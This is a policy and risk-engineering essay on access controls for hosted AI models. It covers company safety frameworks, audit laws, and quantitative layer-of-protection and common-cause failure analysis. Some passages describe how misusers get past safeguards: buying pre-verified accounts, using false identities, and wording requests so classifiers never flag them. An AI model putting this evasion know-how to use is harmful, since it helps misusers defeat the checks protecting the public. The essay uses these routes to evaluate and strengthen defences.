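Large developers now commonly publish safety policies. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that by November 2025, at least 12 companies had a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. It also found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

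OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lists "trust-based access" as one way to justify releasing a dangerous model. The justification is that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm, but an identity check can't establish what they intend.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was more demanding. Before giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, the company had to show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. By the earlier calculation, a gate that replaces a classifier whose PFD is 0.01 would need a PFD of about 0.01 too. The policy did not require a numerical comparison, so an auditor would have to decide what counted as equivalent.

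Google DeepMind's account is the most cautious of the three about what its evidence can support. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose restricting dangerous models to vetted groups of users and particular uses, which they say would reduce the "surface area" of dangerous capabilities that attackers can target. They also suggest restricting users who often trigger the safety monitors.

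To check the whole set of safeguards, the company's testers try to misuse the model. A real attacker might put in much more effort, so Shah and colleagues would give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser settings. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards. These tests can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) also requires relating that difficulty to overall risk, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge needs more research.

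None of the three companies appears to have published a measured failure rate for an access control, although they can publish such figures for other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* update includes developers' own results for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. An equivalent figure for access controls would be the share of banned testers who regained an account within ten attempts.

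In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law make independent evaluation compulsory. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and ask questions about safeguards. They would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims. This would be a real improvement, though a right to reasonable answers is weaker than a right to inspect the logs. A developer could truthfully answer that it reviews flagged accounts promptly, and the evaluator might never learn that ten of them took 20 days.

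### What the laws and codes ask for

| Instrument | Are access controls compulsory? | Is evidence that they work compulsory? | Is a public statement compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign | No, vetted access is one example of a safeguard | A justification of the overall risk, sent to the regulator | A summary, where necessary |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | An audit of whether the developer follows its own framework | Yes |
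| California SB 53 | No | No independent audit | Yes |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No, they set rules for assessors and auditors | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | No, voluntary | No, voluntary | No, voluntary |
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Yes, for foreign customers, had it taken effect | No failure rate, but a yearly certification | No |

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists staged release as an example of a safeguard, such as first limiting API access to vetted users. A company that signs the code can choose other safeguards, but it must adopt appropriate ones that hold up against people trying to defeat them, and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. If that explanation relied on vetting, the AI Office could reasonably ask for test results, but the code doesn't set an acceptable failure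 rate for vetting.

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own promises

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois's law with those of California and New York, and finds that only Illinois requires yearly independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

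The developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to judge whether its safeguards are effective. The auditor checks whether the developer follows this framework. The Act's main safety provisions don't mention identity checks, access tiers or bans. With each new model, the developer must publish any general restrictions on its use, so a usage policy is the only access measure that is close to compulsory.

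How much an auditor can learn about access controls therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer's framework includes a promise of "appropriate vetting", the auditor can confirm that somebody vets applicants. If the developer promises that testers will make 29 attempts by each route after every change of vendor, and that none will get in, the auditor can check the results and use them to support a PFD of 0.1.

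The second developer has given the public far more, but it has also created more ways to break the law, so lawyers are likely to prefer the vaguer promise. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so embarrassment may be the greater deterrent.

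Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes operate as intended. The law is moving in that direction, but an identity check can operate as intended and still admit misusers who show their own passports.

The Act gives the auditor fairly strong powers, including access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These should include logs and overrides if the framework relies on them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. This covers the "named owner" in the table of records.

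The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no copies. This should protect passport data, though it makes a second opinion harder to get. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The failure rate of an identity check could plausibly qualify, since misusers could use it to decide where to try. The public might then learn that the auditor was satisfied without learning the failure rate.

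#### Cases outside the definition

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

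The best-documented failures of access controls would probably fall outside this definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooting involved none of the listed kinds of conduct. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, which a developer could call meaningful oversight. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview reportedly built simple websites. A developer could still describe its bans and trusted-access checks in its framework, but the law gives developers little reason to do so for harms on this scale.

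### California: rules for the auditors

In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Two further laws, passed in September 2026, deal with the people who might check such frameworks.

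The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill and its earlier versions, these bodies must have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics for doing so. A PFD for an access control could be one of those metrics if a designated body chose to use it. Developers don't have to hire one of these bodies, since the framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

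Under an early version, if an approved body had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or damage would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers legal credit for safeguards, and the value of that credit would have depended on the certifier's standards. A certificate granted for having an identity check, without evidence of how often it fails, could have protected a developer whose check did very little. The final version drops this presumption.

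The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only people on a state register may sell or carry out the AI audits that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must turn down work if a financial or personal interest could impair their judgement, and they must sign a statement that they followed the law's rules. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage auditors from being lenient in the hope of being hired.

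Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and California's register has to open a year later. These deadlines suggest a slower start than Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicted. She told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Voluntary federal schemes and a stalled proposal

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, and they met the deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House then briefed companies on the framework but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Without access to the framework, an outside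 auditor can't check whether a reviewed model met the standard or whether the standard covers access controls, though it may be sensible to keep individual test questions secret.

Six technology companies signed a separate White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditor could examine every record in the first table if the company allowed it. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that gave its auditor only the written policies would face no legal penalty. The accord also probably wouldn't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts federal rules as a substitute only if they require independent audits.

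The one proposal to make identity checks compulsory came from the US Department of Commerce in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers (companies that rent out computers) and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, verify the identities of foreign customers, and certify each year that they had a programme for doing so. It doesn't appear to have become a final rule.

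Even if the rule had been in force, it would have left most of the problem with hosted models untouched, because it was written for customers who rent computing power to run their own software, not for people who ask a chatbot questions. It might have made relays harder to run anonymously on American servers, since resellers of AI access need to rent a server somewhere. But a reseller could still have rented from a foreign company the rule didn't cover, or passed the check under a real name.

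## Adding the measures up without counting one control twice

Suppose an auditor confirms that a provider's identity check and its bans each fail one time in ten. As many as one misuser in ten could get past both, because whatever gets a person past the identity check may also get them back in after a ban. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in a hundred, but that assumes the failures are independent.

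Engineers call a single fault that disables two or more safeguards a common-cause failure. Bridges and colleagues count protection layers as independent only if no single failure can disable two of them. Most access controls around a hosted model probably don't meet this condition, because they rely on the same link between an account and a person.

### How one false identity defeats three controls

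A banned user can buy an account that somebody else opened and that has already passed the identity check. If the seller also got it into a trusted-access tier, the buyer gets the extra capabilities. When the provider notices the misuse, it closes the account and blocks the person named on it instead of the buyer, who can then go back to the seller for another account.

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several safeguards to that fault. Here the root cause is that working false identities are for sale. The coupling factor is that the identity check, the tier and the ban all depend on the provider's record of who owns the account.

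Rausand and Lundteigen also list shared software, staff and procedures as coupling factors. Persona checks both individuals and organisations for Daybreak, so a fault in its software could let unauthorised users in by either route.

Describing one safeguard as several can easily hide a shared component. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies model a shut-off system with two sensors, one controller and two valves as two separate systems. This lowered the calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD), but only because the calculation ignored the shared controller and any fault that could affect both sensors or both valves. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it listed identity verification, the search for returning users and account termination as three layers, because keeping one person out requires all three.

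### The beta-factor model

The usual way to put a number on this problem is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all the safeguards together. For two controls with the same PFD, *p*:

chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If each control has a PFD of 0.1 and half of the failures are common:

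0.5 × 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525

That is about five times the 0.01 that simple multiplication gives. (Rausand and Lundteigen's own formula is for equipment that can fail unnoticed between tests, so it also averages over the time between them.)

| Share of failures that are common (β) | Two controls at 0.1 | Three controls at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
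| 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 0.0501 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With β at 0.5, a third control makes almost no difference. The chance that all the controls fail can't drop below β × p, however many the provider adds.

Nobody seems to have measured β for access controls. For sensors and valves, a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1 and 10 per cent. An older checklist by Humphreys gives 30 per cent for a system rated worst on every factor. A β of 0.5, or 50 per cent, is therefore very high for equipment.

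It may still be too low for people who deliberately look for a shared weakness. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes an attacker who makes a reservoir's water level look low and suppresses the alarms at the same time. The controller keeps the gates closed, and the operator has no reason to intervene while the water rises. Either fault could happen by accident, but an attacker can time them to coincide. A second water-level sensor may not help if both sensors use the same part of the network.

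β also depends on the attacker class. A criminal group with a steady supply of verified accounts can use them to pass the identity check and to return after a ban, so nearly all failures are common to both controls. A novice who got in once with a borrowed passport may not be able to borrow another, so a ban may still keep them out after the identity check has failed.

The model has a further limitation here because Fleming defined β for identical devices, and an identity check and a ban are very different controls. Analysts can use an average for devices that differ, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the failure rates are of the same order of magnitude.

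If the analyst knows what the shared cause is, it can have its own term. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* uses q_cc for the probability that a shared cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ for their separate failure probabilities when it doesn't. This gives:

chance that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Suppose one novice in ten can get a working false identity, and each control fails one time in ten against the rest:

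0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109

False identities account for 92 per cent of these failures. If both controls worked perfectly against everyone else, the total would fall only to 0.1. Halving the share of novices who can get a false identity would reduce it to about 0.06.

### A scenario with 222 attempts a year

The following scenario uses illustrative numbers to show how much the method of counting can matter. Each year 200 novices, 20 organised groups and 2 state-backed teams set out to use a hosted model for several weeks on a project that could cause serious harm. All of a misuser's retries count as part of the same attempt, and the attempt passes the access controls if the misuser keeps access long enough to finish the work.

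A generous analyst credits the usage policy, the identity check and the ban with a PFD of 0.1 each, for everybody:

222 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.22 attempts a year

On this count, one attempt gets through every four or five years.

A strict analyst gives the policy no credit as a layer and counts the identity check and the ban as a single layer, with a PFD of 0.1 for novices. That figure is plausible if the provider verifies every account, bans misusers within days and has test results to support it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI verifies every account, so 0.1 would be too favourable to either today.

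The strict analyst gives the same layer no credit against organised groups and state-backed teams, which can get new identities through recruits, front companies or government papers. This follows the structure of *Cyber LOPA*, whose formula includes, for each initiating event, only the layers that could stop that event. Summing over the attacker classes gives:

| Attacker class | Attempts a year | Pass, generous count | PFD, strict count | Pass, strict count |
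|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Organised groups | 20 | 0.02 | 1 | 20 |
| State-backed teams | 2 | 0.002 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 222 | 0.22 | | 42 |

The strict total is about 190 times the generous one. Removing the policy's credit raises the total from 0.22 to 2.2, treating the identity check and the ban as one layer raises it to 22, and limiting the credit to novices raises it to 42. The last correction only about doubles the total, but the number of organised groups and state-backed teams that get through rises tenfold, from 2.2 to 22.

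An analyst who finds it too harsh to count the two controls as a single layer could keep both for novices and apply the beta-factor model with β at 0.5. Then 10.5 novices (200 × 0.0525) would get through, bringing the total to 32.5. This is no longer ordinary layer of protection analysis (LOPA), though. Bridges and colleagues insist that LOPA can't handle layers that are not independent, and that the analyst must use an event tree or a fault tree, more detailed methods that can represent shared causes.

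### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption of the strict count at a time:

| Assumption | Novices who pass | Groups and teams that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count, unchanged | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| Deterrence halves the number of novices | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| The combined layer has a PFD of 0.01 for novices | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| The ban comes too late to stop anyone | 200 | 22 | 222 |
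| There are ten times as many novices | 200 | 22 | 222 |
| The combined layer also has a PFD of 0.1 for organised groups | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The speed of the ban has the largest effect of anything a provider can test. If the ban comes after the response window, 180 more attempts get through, while halving the number of novices prevents only 10. For a project that takes one afternoon instead of several weeks, the ban would normally come too late, so the total would start at 222.

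Underestimating the number of novices tenfold would matter just as much. It would also be harder to detect, because a provider can check the timing of bans in its own logs but can't count the people who planned misuse without triggering a flag.

The totals are less useful if only organised groups and state-backed teams have the skill to cause the harm. In that case, 22 dangerous attempts get through in every row except the last, however many novices the controls stop. The provider would then learn most by testing whether any of its controls can keep out an organised group.

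### What the remaining attempts still face

The 42 attempts that pass aren't 42 disasters. On ordinary accounts, these people still have to deal with the model's refusals and with content classifiers, and many projects would fail for unrelated reasons. (Somebody who gets into a trusted-access tier may face fewer of these safeguards.)

The count matters because it determines how good the technical safeguards have to be. Suppose the provider will tolerate one successful attempt every ten years, or 0.1 a year:

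| Count of attempts that pass | Highest PFD the technical safeguards can have |
|---|---|
| Generous, 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Strict, 42 | 0.0024, or one failure in 420 |
| Strict with a late ban, 222 | 0.00045, or one failure in 2,220 |

Under the generous count, the provider could release the model with technical safeguards that fail almost half the time. Overstating how much access controls reduce risk can therefore do harm even when the controls are fairly good.

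Double counting can also occur because many bans start with a flag from a classifier. Suppose that 1 per cent of novices word their requests in a way that the classifier never recognises. They get their answers and raise no flag that could lead to a ban. Multiplying the classifier's 0.01 by the combined access layer's 0.1 predicts that 0.2 of the 200 novices succeed each year. If nothing else would reveal the misuse, the correct number is 2.

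*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that protection channels measure different things or use different technologies, so that a single cause is less likely to make them fail together. For an AI provider, this could mean letting evidence other than the text of requests trigger some bans, such as linked payments, shared devices or reports from other companies. Such evidence would help only if it arrived in time, and linked payments would not expose a novice with a single account.

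### Do many weak measures add up?

Strict counting can also be unfair to a provider that relies on many small obstacles. Suppose five measures each stop 40 per cent of novices, independently of each other. The share who get past all five is:

0.6⁵ = 0.078

Together the five measures reduce misuse more than tenfold, but none of them reaches tenfold alone. An analyst who judged each one separately against a tenfold threshold would credit none of them, and would predict 200 successful novices instead of 16.

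Nobody appears to have published this objection about AI access controls, but process engineers have made a similar one. In *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*, Jin points out that many processes have protection layers that are partly dependent. Assuming these layers are independent may be too optimistic, and ignoring one of them may be too pessimistic. Jin uses the example of a long-distance gas pipeline and proposes combining an event tree for the accident with fault trees for the layers.

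Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations of AI safeguards can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A provider that gets no credit for small obstacles may also stop maintaining them.

LOPA can accommodate part of the objection. The provider could treat the five measures as one layer and have testers attempt the whole sequence. If the tests supported a combined PFD of 0.1, the bundle would earn credit even though no single measure could. The tests would also show whether the measures are independent. If each measure stops the same impatient 40 per cent of novices, the other 60 per cent get past all five and the bundle has a PFD of 0.6. Another shared cause of failure is the sale of ready-made accounts, since one purchase may let the buyer avoid every obstacle at sign-up.

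The rest of the objection is about exhaustion, which a PFD represents badly. Suppose a project takes 40 days, each of the five measures adds 12 days, and every novice gives up after 90. With four measures the project takes 88 days and nobody gives up, but a fifth brings it to 100 days and everybody does. Separate failure probabilities for each measure can't predict this result, because each measure's effect depends on how much delay the others have already caused. Multiplying separate factors would be correct only if every additional 12 days made the same share of the people still trying give up.

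Such effects belong in Clymer and colleagues' time-cost model, which adds the delays together. However, an organised group that can work for a year would still finish the 100-day project.

The time model's result can replace the access-control factors in the worked scenario, but it can't be used alongside them. If the model estimated that all the obstacles together, including bans, stop three quarters of novices, 50 of the 200 would get through, and adding the 22 groups and teams would make 72. Taking a further 0.1 for the identity check and the ban would count their delays twice.

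Ordinary LOPA gives no credit for a fourfold reduction, so its estimate would be 222 attempts, and the objectors would be right that in this case it is too high by a factor of three. But the 72 depends on an uncertain estimate of how patient novices are. If they are much more patient than estimated, the number could be close to 222. A provider could reasonably use the time model to decide whether to add another small obstacle, and still design its technical safeguards for 222 attempts.
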